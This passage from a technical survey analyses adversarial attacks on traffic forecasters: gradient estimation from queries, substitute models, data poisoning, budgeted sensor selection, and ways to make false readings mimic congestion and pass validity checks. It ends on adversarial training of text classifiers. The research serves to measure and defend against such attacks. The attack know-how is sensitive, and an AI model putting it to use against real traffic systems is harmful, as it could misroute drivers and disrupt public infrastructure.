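| STGCN | 5.9 → 27.0 | 2.1 → 8.2 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 → 26.4 | 2.0 → 29.0 |
| STTN | 4.7 → 10.3 | 2.1 → 5.5 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 → 14.4 | 2.1 → 6.7 |

DCRNN was the most vulnerable overall, probably because errors in its early forecasts carry over into later ones. On PEMS-BAY, its error at the five sensors rose by 27 miles per hour. If forecasts at the other sensors stayed the same, the average error over all 325 sensors would rise by only 0.4 miles per hour. For Graph WaveNet, the average would rise by 0.06, which an operator watching overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice.

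Zhang argues that an attacker would want these local errors in particular, for example to make a rival route look slow or to send drivers past a particular place. For that purpose, controlling five sensors on the right road could be more useful than controlling 33 spread across the Bay Area.

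## Attacks on traffic forecasters without access to the model

An outside attacker is unlikely to know the parameters of a traffic agency's forecaster, and without them cannot compute the gradients that PGD needs. The attacker can either estimate the gradients by feeding the forecaster slightly different readings and comparing the resulting forecasts, or train a substitute model and use its gradients, as Liu, Liu and Jiang did with STAWNET in their black-box test.

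### A gradient from two queries

*Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) estimates the model's gradient from queries. Its "diffusion attack" alters a few sensors to change the forecasts across the whole network. Success is measured by how far the forecasts move from the original ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know future traffic.

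The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one reading at a time. That takes two queries per reading, or nearly 5,000 for the 2,484 readings of a METR-LA input. Zhu and colleagues use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which nudges every chosen reading at once and needs only two queries:

$$\widehat{\nabla\Phi}(U_n) = \frac{\Phi(U_n + c_n\Delta_n) - \Phi(U_n - c_n\Delta_n)}{2c_n\Delta_n}$$

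$U_n$ holds the changes to the readings at step *n*, and Φ is the total effect on the forecasts. $\Delta_n$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each reading under attack, and $c_n$ sets the size of the nudge. Division by $\Delta_n$ is entry by entry.

Suppose there are two readings and the true gradient is (3, −1). If the random list is (+1, +1), the two effects partly cancel to give 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimate is (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second reading. If the list is (+1, −1), the effects add up to 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (3, −1). A single estimate is poor, but the errors cancel over the attack's 30,000 steps.

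The limits on the false readings are very loose. An altered reading can be anywhere from zero to 1.5 times its true value, so if traffic is moving at 60 miles per hour, a sensor could report any speed from 0 to 90.

### Effect per unit of cost

Some sensors are harder to tamper with than others, so Zhu and colleagues give each one a difficulty score and limit the total score of the sensors attacked. Choosing the best set within that limit is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items that a bag can hold. There are too many combinations of 207 sensors to check, so they use a greedy rule. They run 100 steps of SPSA on all the sensors together, record how far the forecast at each sensor moves, and divide that by the sensor's difficulty score. The attacker then takes the sensors with the highest ratios until the total score reaches the limit.

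This invented example has a budget of 10.

| Sensor | Effect | Cost | Effect ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

An attacker who considered only the effect would use the whole budget on A and achieve a total effect of 6. With the greedy rule, the attacker would pick C and B and achieve 9.

The score is a rough guide, because it measures how much a sensor's own forecast changes when every reading changes. The attacker would rather know how much altering that one sensor's readings changes the forecasts for all the other sensors.

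In the experiments, attacking a sensor uses one unit of the budget for each of its links in the graph. The average Los Angeles sensor has 14 links, so a budget of 50 covers three or four average sensors. Zhu and colleagues present the method as needing only the forecaster's inputs and outputs, but these link counts also give it some information about the graph.

### Why the victims must be scattered

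Each layer of graph convolution can carry a false reading only one link further. Zhu and colleagues prove that in a network with *L* layers it can affect only forecasts within *L* links, or hops:

$$\phi_i(U) \le M W^L \left\|\hat{A}^L_{i\cdot}\,|U|\right\|_2^2$$

$\phi_i(U)$ is the squared change in the forecast at sensor *i*. *M* and *W* limit how much the output step and the weights of each layer can enlarge a difference, and $\hat{A}$ is the link-weight matrix. The proof works back from the output. Each layer multiplies the difference between real and altered values by $\hat{A}$ once, and the ReLU step cannot enlarge it, so *L* layers give a factor of $\hat{A}^L$. The entry of $\hat{A}^L$ for sensors *i* and *h* is zero if no path of *L* or fewer links joins them. Unlike the bound by Liu, Liu and Jiang, this one keeps the link weights.

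Attacking two neighbouring sensors mostly disturbs the same forecasts, so an attacker who wants to affect the whole network should spread the attacked sensors out. According to Zhu and colleagues, most graph forecasters have no more than three layers. When they attacked a single sensor, it mainly affected that sensor and those one or two links away. The sensors their method chose were spread across both cities.

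The result sets a looser limit for some forecasters. DCRNN repeats its graph convolution at each time step, so a false reading can spread further, and Graph WaveNet's learned links connect every pair of sensors. Even two hops can cover a good part of the Los Angeles network, where each sensor has 14 neighbours on average.

### Los Angeles and Hong Kong

Zhu and colleagues attacked STGCN, T-GCN (graph convolution with a recurrent network) and A3T-GCN (T-GCN with attention). Each forecaster predicted only the next five minutes. They used one week of Los Angeles data from METR-LA and data from 179 Hong Kong roads in May 2020. They tried to lower the forecasts to create imaginary congestion. With a budget of 50, the attack changed the forecasts by these averages, in km/h as published.

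| Choice of sensors | LA: STGCN | LA: T-GCN | LA: A3T-GCN | HK: STGCN | HK: T-GCN | HK: A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.30 | 3.64 | 4.22 |
| Random | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 14.61 | 8.74 | 20.42 |
| Largest effect | 3.18 | 1.46 | 7.66 | 18.60 | 7.43 | 28.97 |
| PageRank ÷ cost | 4.74 | 3.69 | 5.06 | 22.63 | 12.99 | 34.47 |
| Effect ÷ cost | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |

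Choosing by effect per cost changed the forecasts by 8% to 23% in Los Angeles and by 24% to 70% in Hong Kong. These percentages don't depend on the unit of speed, but the Los Angeles figures are probably in miles per hour. The paper gives an average speed of 58 km/h there, which would be very slow for freeways over a whole week, and METR-LA records speeds in miles per hour.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong is more vulnerable because its traffic changes so much during the day. A simpler explanation is that the attacker could attack a larger share of the network. Hong Kong roads have two links on average, so a budget of 50 covers about 25 roads, or 14% of the total, compared with less than 2% of the sensors in Los Angeles. Having few neighbours may also matter. Zhang found that every attack did more damage on PeMS-D4, and attributes this partly to its sensors having fewer redundant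 neighbours.

The costs also explain why picking the sensors with the most links did worst here, although it gave the largest error in three of Zhang's four tests. Zhang fixed the number of sensors at five, but here picking the most linked sensors used up the budget on very few of them.

### Training with parts of the network missing

Zhu and colleagues also attacked forecasters trained with dropout, DropNode or DropEdge. During training, their version of dropout randomly removes 30% of sensors' readings, DropNode removes 30% of the sensors from the graph, and DropEdge removes 30% of the links. They recommend dropout because it usually weakened the attack and, they write, kept the forecasts accurate.

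Their results only partly support this. Dropout reduced the damage in all six combinations of city and forecaster when the attacked sensors were chosen by PageRank and cost, but in only three of the six under their own attack.

The most impressive of those three results is misleading because the forecaster also became less accurate. Dropout cut the change in A3T-GCN's Los Angeles forecasts from 12.74 to 3.07, but accuracy on unaltered data fell from 89.04% to 72.71%, and the root mean square error rose from 6.43 to 16.02. A forecaster that has learned less from its inputs will react less when they change. STGCN in Hong Kong is a better example, since dropout roughly halved the change, from 23.34 to 11.89, while accuracy rose slightly, from 92.88% to 93.20%.

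DropEdge made some forecasters much easier to attack. With DropEdge, the attack changed A3T-GCN's Hong Kong forecasts by an average of 91.77 km/h, or 231% of their original values. If the forecasts fell, as the attacker intended, many must have been negative, and an operator could reject those immediately.

### The price in queries

The attack takes 30,000 steps with two queries each, or about 60,000 queries for one set of readings, compared with a few hundred for most of the text attacks. A live forecaster that gives one answer every five minutes would take 208 days to answer them, and the traffic would have changed long before then. The attacker would therefore need a private copy of the forecaster, or a service that accepts invented readings for the whole network and answers about 200 queries a second. Zhu and colleagues recommend updating the forecaster often, because the attack depends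 on repeated trials against the same model.

Feeding false data to a live service is much easier than querying it so often. Zhu and colleagues describe a German artist who slowly pulled a handcart with 99 phones running Google Maps along an empty street, which the service then showed as congested. This changed the current traffic data without any optimisation, but it gave the artist little control over any forecast.

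### General-purpose forecasters

Query attacks need fewer queries against a model that forecasts one sensor at a time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six such models. These foundation models are trained on data from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. One of the eight test datasets contains speeds from 323 road sensors in Seattle. Each input was 128 past readings from one sensor.

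The main query attack, SimBA, adds a random pattern of changes to the readings. If this moves the forecast further from the original, the attack keeps the pattern. Otherwise, it tries the opposite change. Patterns built from wavelets, which cover short stretches of time, worked better than changes to single readings. ZOO, which estimates the gradient one reading at a time, was the weakest method. With 500 queries, it can test each of the 128 readings only about twice.

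The table shows the increase in error on the Seattle data, averaged over four sizes of change and four proportions of altered readings. The error before the attack is given as a percentage of the average speed.

| Model | Error before attack | Increase under PGD (white-box) | Increase under SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7% | 2,745% | 96% |
| Moirai | 7% | 161% | 44% |
| UniTS | 7% | 34% | 1% |
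| TimeMoE | 6% | 25% | 39% |
| Chronos | 8% | – | 15% |
| TabPFN-TS | 10% | – | 84% |

TimesFM's error under PGD works out at about twice the average speed, so its forecasts must have been absurd. SimBA nearly doubled TimesFM's error, which is a smaller effect but would be harder to spot. UniTS was as accurate as TimesFM on unaltered data, and SimBA hardly affected it, so its greater robustness did not make it less accurate.

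TimeMoE did better against PGD than against SimBA on all eight datasets, even though PGD used its gradients, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. TimeMoE sends each input through a selection of smaller networks, and Zhang and colleagues think switching between them disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort numbers into a fixed set of bins, much as a text classifier looks up word pieces, so the researchers used only query attacks on them.

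An attacker can also push a forecast towards chosen values. When the target was half the original values, which for a road would look like a jam, SimBA moved TimesFM's forecasts 61% of the way to the target on average across the datasets. The same attack moved UniTS's forecasts further from the target. Changing only part of a forecast was much harder for most models.

These attacks may be less subtle than the paper suggests, because Zhang and colleagues multiply the limit ε by the variance of the series. If a sensor's speeds have a standard deviation of 10 miles per hour, the variance is 100, and ε = 0.5 allows changes of 50 miles per hour, whereas scaling by the standard deviation would allow only 5.

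### Training a substitute

Training a substitute model takes many predictions from the target model, but later attacks need no more of them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (Poudel and Li, 2021) tested this approach with hourly traffic flow from 150 sensors in Los Angeles, recorded between January 2018 and June 2019. The forecasters predict the next 12 hours from the previous 12.

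They fed 9,157 inputs to the target, recorded its forecasts, and trained a substitute to reproduce them. They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for images, because it had done well at classifying time series. They removed pooling, which condenses neighbouring values into one, from its early layers to preserve more of the pattern over time, and resized its input and output. They then used the substitute to compute FGSM changes for 2,616 other inputs and gave the altered inputs to the target. They also tried a version of FGSM with ten smaller steps.

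The 9,157 inputs were ordinary traffic data, so an attacker might not need to send any queries. Anyone who could see the readings and the forecasts could record them instead. Recording 9,157 pairs would take just over a year with hourly forecasts, or about a month with a new forecast every five minutes.

This attack resembles an image attack more than the other traffic attacks do. Its budget of 0.2 standard deviations is about 3.7% of the data's range, compared with about 3% for the usual image budget, and it alters all 1,800 readings. The attacker must therefore control every sensor, despite knowing nothing about the model.

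Poudel and Li attacked two graph forecasters, DCRNN and GCGRNN, as well as a linear regression and a historical average. GCGRNN learns its own links between sensors. The table gives the root mean square error in vehicles per hour.

| Forecaster | Before attack | FGSM | Ten smaller steps | Increase under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN | 529.88 | 669.87 | 607.14 | 26.41% |
| DCRNN | 770.04 | 1,186.41 | 1,013.66 | 54.07% |
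| Historical average | 935.46 | 935.46 | 935.46 | 0% |
| Linear regression | 1,870.43 | 1,916.83 | 1,891.21 | 2.48% |

FGSM worked better than the repeated attack, the reverse of the usual result with white-box access. The repeated attack's extra steps may exploit details of the substitute model that the target doesn't share. The repeated attack also made smaller changes to the readings.

Poudel and Li conclude that the substitute closely resembles DCRNN, since DCRNN's forecasts changed most. But DCRNN may just be more sensitive than the other forecasters. It was also the most vulnerable overall in Zhang's white-box tests, which used no substitute.

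The linear regression is less robust than its 2.48% rise in error suggests. If the paper's distance figures are sums of squared changes, which fits the errors in the table, FGSM changed a typical reading by about 430 vehicles per hour. It changed the regression's forecasts by about 419, almost as much as GCGRNN's (426), and DCRNN's by 986. The regression's error hardly rose because it was already so large that changes of this size, unrelated to the existing errors, added little to it.

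### What immunity costs

The historical average is immune to this attack. It predicts traffic at 8 a.m. next Monday from the same hour on previous Mondays and ignores current readings, so altering them has no effect. For the same reason, it cannot respond to an accident or an unusually quiet day.

Replacing GCGRNN with the historical average would make forecasts worse with or without an attack, because the historical average's error is 77% higher than GCGRNN's on unaltered data and 40% higher than GCGRNN's under attack. The attack raises DCRNN's error to 27% above that of the historical average, but DCRNN still has the lower average squared error unless it is under attack more than about a third of the time.

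A stronger attack would change this comparison. Liu, Liu and Jiang's black-box attack more than doubled Graph WaveNet's error, though it was allowed to change each reading by far more.

### Poisoned training data

A forecaster that ignores current readings is still not protected from false ones once they enter the historical record. If it averages the last four weeks, a reading that is 400 vehicles too low reduces the forecast for that hour by 100 vehicles in each of the next four weeks. Retraining a forecaster on recorded data carries a similar risk. Phones and vehicles supply much of the traffic data, so an attacker may be able to add false records by contributing data as any other user does.

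Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, show how an attacker could poison the data to produce a particular model. ("ITS" stands for intelligent transportation systems.) The attacker first decides what the victim should learn, then looks for training data that lead to it:

$$\min_{x}\; |S(x) - y^*| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \bar{x}\| \le \delta$$

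$S(x)$ is the model trained on the data $x$, $y^*$ is the attacker's target model, and $\bar{x}$ is the honest data. The limit $δ$ keeps the changes small. In each round, the attacker finds the training example that most influences the distance to the target model, shifts it in the most useful direction and retrains the model.

Physical rules complicate the search. In a model of queues at traffic lights, for example, green times must stay between a minimum and a maximum. When the best solution reaches one of these limits, its response to the data can have a sharp corner, where an ordinary gradient does not exist. The function |*x*| has such a corner at zero, where the slope changes from −1 to +1. Wang and colleagues use the slopes on either side of the corner instead, and prove that under certain conditions the search converges to any target model that some training data could produce.

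The method was tested on a simple linear classifier that detects lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The attacker knew the model and all its training data, so this is a white-box result. It does not show that an outsider could poison a traffic forecaster.

An outsider would have to design the poison on a substitute model and hope that it also harmed the real one. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by members of their group on whether poison transfers between traffic forecasters. They class it, along with the attacks of Zhu and colleagues and of Liu, Liu and Jiang, as poisoning that alters a small part of the data and accounts for the range of vehicle speeds. But those two attacks alter the inputs of forecasters that are already trained, so their success is not evidence about poisoning.

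Research on other kinds of models suggests that the choice of substitute matters a lot. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, reports that poison works better when the substitute is about as complex as the target, and that designing it against several models at once helps it transfer. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, found that earlier attacks that poisoned images lost much of their effect when the victim used a different training method than the attacker had assumed. Their own attack alternates between the gradients of two training methods, and its poison transferred much better, including to training methods they had not used to design it.

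## Making false traffic readings plausible

A small change to a traffic reading can stand out, because an operator can compare it with the sensor's earlier readings or with the next sensor along the road. Suppose a sensor reports a steady 65 miles per hour, and an attacker makes it report 61, 69, 61 and 69. Each reading has changed by only 4 miles per hour, or 0.05 on a scale where 1 is 80 miles per hour, but the sensor looks broken. If the readings from several neighbouring sensors fall together from 65 to 25 over twenty minutes, the change is ten times as large but looks like a traffic jam.

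Zhang therefore drops the size limit and asks whether a false reading fits the readings around it.

The artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a jam in Berlin with a handcart of 99 phones. His *Google Maps Hacks* (2020) notes that turning a green street red on the map can send drivers another way. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the jam appeared only while the cart was moving, and a single vehicle driving past at normal speed made Maps show normal traffic again.

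*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) cites earlier virtual jams in Google Maps and Waze, from 2013 and 2014. Zhang also cites security research on injecting false signals into road detectors, which can make them report nonexistent vehicles. These cases show that false readings can get into a traffic system, but they are not evidence about forecasters, because the Berlin map showed current traffic and nobody measured a prediction.

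### One value for each moment

A forecaster that takes 12 readings per sensor uses the 8:00 reading in its 8:00 forecast, again in its 8:05 forecast, and so on until 8:55. Most attacks alter the input to each forecast separately, so they may raise the 8:00 reading for one forecast and lower it for the next. A tampered sensor cannot do that, because it sends the 8:00 reading only once. To vary the reading, the attacker would have to break into the system that stores the readings and rewrite them before every forecast.

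Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require a single change for each moment:

$$\delta_{n,l} = \delta_{i,j} = p_t, \qquad |p_t| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t|$$

Here $\delta_{n,l}$ is the change to the *l*-th reading in window *n*. If that reading is also the *j*-th reading in window *i*, both windows must contain the same change, $p_t$. The second part limits the change to a share ε of the true reading $v_t$, and ε was 10% in the main tests.

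To choose the change, the attack adds up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,v_t \in x_i} \nabla_{v_t} L\left(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

Suppose a reading appears in three windows, with gradients of +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. Separate attacks would raise it in the first window and lower it in the other two. The gradients sum to +0.2, so the consistent attack raises the reading in all three windows, which makes the attack slightly weaker in the second and third. Su and colleagues repeat this for ten steps and carry part of each step's direction into the next. At each step, they compute one gradient per window and reuse it for all the readings in that window, so the attack takes about as long as PGD.

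They tested it on three datasets, one of which records the occupancy of Californian roads. Each forecast used 96 past readings to predict the next 96. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error across four forecasters when every attack had to use one value per moment.

| Data | FGSM | PGD | Su and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 4.6% | 10.9% |
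| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Road occupancy | 3.1% | 1.9% | 9.5% |

They also ran the attacks on the road data without this rule for one forecaster, TimesNet. FGSM raised the error by 85.9% when it could use different values in each window, and by 3.8% when it could not. Their own attack raised it by 15.5%.

The 3.8% probably understates what a consistent version of FGSM could do. To make the older attacks consistent, Su and colleagues picked one of the conflicting values at random for each moment, which destroys much of the coordination between the changes. The drop from 85.9% to 15.5% is a better measure of how much the consistency rule weakens an attack. Published results for traffic attacks that treat each input separately therefore likely overstate what someone who can only tamper with sensors could achieve. The size of the overstatement is unclear, because a window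 of 96 readings leaves more room for contradictions than a window of 12.

Even the 15.5% depends on knowledge that a live attacker would not have. Each forecast uses 12 readings to predict the next 12, so the 8:00 reading is last used in the 8:55 forecast, which predicts traffic up to 9:55. To add up all the gradients for that reading at 8:00, the attacker would need to know the true speeds for almost the next two hours. The attack also depends on access to the model. When Su and colleagues built it on one forecaster and used it on the others, the other forecasters' errors on the road data rose by an average of only 2.1%.

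### Attacks on live data

A live attacker can change only the newest reading, since the earlier ones have already been sent. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes this restriction for classifiers that take a moving window of measurements as input. An adversarial window is "extendable" if some permitted change to the next reading makes the following window adversarial too. In a window of 12 readings, 11 are already fixed, so the false reading that does the most damage now may leave the attacker with no good option when the next reading is due five minutes later.

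*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on when to attack. The attacker knows the model but sees only a limited buffer of recent data. At each step, the forecaster predicts a range that should contain the next value. The attack compares the width of this range with recent widths and alters the input only when the range is unusually wide, which happens in fewer than 10% of steps. It makes the alteration with FGSM or one of two iterative versions of it.

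The tests of INTARG used household electricity data, not traffic data. At the moments under attack, the forecaster's error was up to 2.42 times as high as under an attack that ignored the ranges.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that INTARG attacks when the forecaster's ranges are wide, which is when the forecaster is least sure. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that it attacks when the forecaster is most confident, and in one passage they equate wide ranges with high confidence, but elsewhere they correctly explain that ranges widen when demand is hard to predict. The forecaster's errors would have been larger at those moments even without an attack. The published comparison does not give those unattacked errors, so part of the factor of 2.42 may come from choosing difficult moments.

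Timing could still help someone attacking a traffic forecaster, because a false reading would be harder to notice while a jam is forming or clearing and speeds are changing quickly. In the electricity tests, a standard detector had more trouble with INTARG, the selective attack, than with the attack that ignored the ranges. In one comparison, the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.165 for INTARG and 0.369 for the other attack. But INTARG has no rule to keep its changes consistent. When it skips a moment, it leaves the input clean, so a reading it falsified earlier apparently returns to its true value.

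### Arrivals and departures

Some traffic data must also obey simple arithmetic. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, attacked forecasts of how people move around a city. Their dataset, TaxiBJ, divides Beijing into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and records how many devices enter and leave each square every half hour. A device that enters one square must have left another nearby, so genuine data satisfy

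$$x_{\mathrm{in}}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} x_{\mathrm{out}}(q)$$

where $x_{\mathrm{in}}(p)$ is the number of arrivals in square *p*, $x_{\mathrm{out}}(q)$ is the number of departures from square *q*, and *A*(*p*) contains the 24 squares within two steps of *p*. The same rule holds with arrivals and departures swapped. If five devices arrive in a square but only three left the squares around it, someone has altered the data or made a mistake.

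Ali and colleagues combined this validity check with a consistency check, which stores earlier inputs and looks for past values that have changed. Together, the checks caught every input altered by FGSM, PGD, or a repeated version of FGSM, and rejected at most 0.5% of genuine inputs.

The consistency check alone would have caught all of those attacks, so this result does not show that the arithmetic check added anything. It also has little bearing on sensor tampering, because someone who falsifies a reading at its source sends only one value for each moment and so automatically passes the consistency check.

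Attackers who knew about the checks mostly passed them. Adding a penalty for failing either check left the attack hardly able to change the forecast. Ali and colleagues did better by applying the same change at every moment, which is automatically consistent, and penalising only violations of the arithmetic rule. About 80% to 100% of the altered inputs then passed, although FGSM did much worse with large budgets. In another version, they matched every false arrival with a false departure nearby, and more than 99.7% of inputs passed.

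These attacks changed the model's inputs directly. An attacker using real devices can add arrivals to a square but cannot remove other people's. Ali and colleagues tested attacks with up to 15,000 devices and concluded that a successful physical attack would need an impractically large number.

Even when Ali and colleagues removed the limit on changes to the input, PGD could not make any of their three models forecast exactly the pattern of crowds they wanted. They suggest that the models had seen too many similar patterns in training to produce very different ones.

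Speeds do not add up the way arrivals and departures do, so no exact rule of this kind can show that a reading in METR-LA or PEMS-BAY is false. The readings around it can only show how likely it is.

### Imitating congestion on one route

An attack on speed data therefore has to look like normal traffic. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, point out that rapid fluctuations can disrupt a forecaster but may also expose the attack, because they break the natural smoothness of the data. Their attack penalises differences between the frequencies in the original and altered readings. They tested it on weather and electricity data.

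Zhang's attack imitates a traffic jam on a particular route. Zhang distinguishes between sensors whose readings the attacker can see, those whose readings the attacker can alter, and those whose forecasts the attacker wants to change. In the experiments, the target is again a corridor of five connected sensors.

Because the attacker sees only part of the network, the attack first estimates the missing readings. One method picks values that keep the differences between linked sensors as small as possible. For example, if an unseen sensor has equally strong links to one sensor at 60 miles per hour and another at 40, its estimate is 50. The attacker then trains a substitute model on public data and uses PGD to minimise

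$$\sum_{i\in S_t} \ell\left(f_\theta(X+\delta)_i,\, y^{\mathrm{jam}}\right) + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\mathrm{sp}}(X+\delta) + \lambda_3 R_{\mathrm{tm}}(X+\delta)$$

- The first term measures how far the forecasts at the target sensors, $S_t$, are from $y^{\mathrm{jam}}$, a low speed that the attacker has chosen. Reducing this gap pulls the forecasts towards a jam. The attacker does not need to know the real future speeds.
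- $\|\delta\|_1$ is the total size of all the changes. This term favours altering only a few readings, but it does not limit how far any one of them can move.
- $R_{\mathrm{sp}}$ adds up the gaps between each sensor and the average of its neighbours. A sensor at 30 miles per hour whose neighbours average 60 contributes 30. If the neighbours slow to 35, it contributes only 5, so the attack favours slowdowns that spread along the road.
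- $R_{\mathrm{tm}}$ adds up the values of $|Z_t - 2Z_{t-1} + Z_{t-2}|$, where $Z_t$ is a sensor's reading at time *t*. Readings of 66, 62 and 58 contribute 0 because the fall is steady. A sudden drop, such as 66, 66, 58, contributes 8, and a zigzag of 66, 58, 66 contributes 16.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 0.02, 1 and 0.3.

The last three terms are penalties rather than strict limits, so the attack can still make an abrupt or isolated change if that lowers the forecast enough. The formula therefore does not guarantee a realistic jam, and Zhang's own detector could tell most of these attacks from real slowdowns. The attack also needs access to more than five sensors, because by default it alters the corridor and all its direct neighbours. On PEMS-BAY, where a sensor has about seven neighbours on average, that probably means a dozen or more.

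### Damage on the corridor

Zhang compared this attack with the norm-bounded one described earlier, which alters only the five target sensors and has a budget of 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the MAE at those sensors, first under the norm-bounded attack and then under the imitation of congestion. The error before either attack was between 1.9 and 7.1.

| Forecaster | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 minutes) |
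|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 8.8; 30.5 | 6.1; 41.1 | 28.4; 61.5 |
| STGCN | 27.0; 29.7 | 8.2; 47.3 | 90.5; 64.8 |
| DCRNN | 26.4; 41.2 | 29.0; 56.5 | 152.7; 102.5 |
| STTN | 10.3; 29.3 | 5.5; 40.2 | 35.6; 36.9 |
| STAGGCN | 14.4; 105.0 | 6.7; 76.4 | 85.1; 137.2 |

The imitation did more damage in 13 of the 15 cases, which shows that penalties for jagged or isolated readings are not enough to prevent large errors. It does not show that realistic changes are more harmful in themselves, because the attack could also alter neighbouring sensors and had no limit on the size of a change.

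Some of these errors would be obvious to an operator. STAGGCN's forecasts on METR-LA were wrong by an average of 105 miles per hour. Since the attack pushes forecasts down, an error of that size on a road with traffic at 65 would mean a predicted speed of −40. Replacing negative forecasts with zero would reduce that error to 65, which is still large but much smaller than the figure in the table.

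The figures are also for an attacker with full access to the forecaster. When Zhang built the norm-bounded attack on one forecaster and used it against another, it still raised the error on the corridor for every pair, but by less. That attack also did more damage when the attacker could see a larger share of the network. Zhang concludes that reaching and observing sensors matters more to an attacker than knowing the model.

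The sensor-selection tests described earlier support this, since choosing sensors from a road map worked about as well as choosing them by saliency. Attacking a connected corridor also caused errors only 5% to 18% lower than the best method did. Someone who wants to disrupt a particular road therefore loses little by attacking the sensors along it.

### A small slowdown on a freeway

Zhang also describes a milder attack on a five-sensor freeway corridor in the PEMS-BAY data. The attack lowered the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. Graph WaveNet's forecast fell to 31, while the true speed was 68.1.

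Five miles take 4.4 minutes at 68.1 miles per hour and 9.7 minutes at 31, a difference that might well lead a navigation service to choose another route. Zhang gives the increase in travel time as 26%, but that figure matches a forecast of 53.9 miles per hour, from a version of the model trained to resist the attack. The undefended model's forecast of 31 miles per hour more than doubles the travel time.

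Zhang reports that the network-wide error barely changed, but the size of the change depends on how long a period the operator averages over. An extra error of about 37 miles per hour at five of 325 sensors adds nearly 0.6 miles per hour to the average at that moment, even if no other forecast changes. That is noticeable when the normal error is about 2. If the attack lasted an hour, it would add only about 0.02 to the average for the day.

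The forecaster turned a fall of 10 miles per hour in the readings into a fall of 37 in the forecast. The model may be responding correctly, because a jam often follows when several sensors in a row slow down together. A review classifier is likewise right to change its answer when an attack has changed the meaning of the review. The forecast could be checked against real occasions when speeds on this corridor fell from about 69 to 59. If traffic then usually slowed to about 30, the forecast was reasonable and only the readings were wrong, but if it usually recovered, the forecaster is too sensitive. Zhang does not report such a comparison.

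If an attacker imitated a jam perfectly, no forecaster could detect the fake from the altered readings alone. It would need evidence that the attacker does not control, such as readings from farther along the road or, as in Berlin, a car that drives through at normal speed.

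## Adversarial training of text classifiers

Adversarial training on images needs only a few PGD steps per update. An attack that has to produce real text must search over words instead. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take about 23 million queries, and the trainer has to repeat the attack as the model changes.

Most defences for text use some form of adversarial training, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). Researchers have reduced the computation it requires by perturbing embeddings instead of words, by attacking only some of the training texts with a faster search, or by searching the region between a word's synonyms.

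### Perturbing the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the word search by taking a single gradient step from the embeddings:

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)$$

*s* is the text's embeddings joined end to end. FGSM moves every value by ε, whereas this rule keeps the gradient's direction and gives the whole change a length of ε. If *g* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ε = 1 the change is (0.6, 0.8). The model then trains on both the original and the perturbed embeddings. Because the model could make the perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings, Miyato and colleagues rescale them to a fixed average and spread.

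Adversarial training on word embeddings reduced a recurrent network's error on IMDB from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random changes to the embeddings reduced it only to 7.20%, so noise was again less effective. A variant called virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels, finds the change that most alters the model's output and trains the model to give the same output as before. With 50,000 unlabelled reviews added, this variant reduced the error to 5.91%. On short film reviews, however, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%.

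Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings during training to keep the model from overfitting its training texts. They did not offer this as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't modify the embeddings directly.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, take several steps instead of one:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

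The gradient $g(\delta_t)$ is taken at the perturbed embeddings, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is its length over all the embedding values. The operator Π shrinks the perturbation if its length exceeds ε.

Taking *K* steps requires *K* forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Standard PGD training uses these passes only to find the final perturbation. But each backward pass can also show how to improve the model's parameters, at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages this information over all the steps and then updates the model once:

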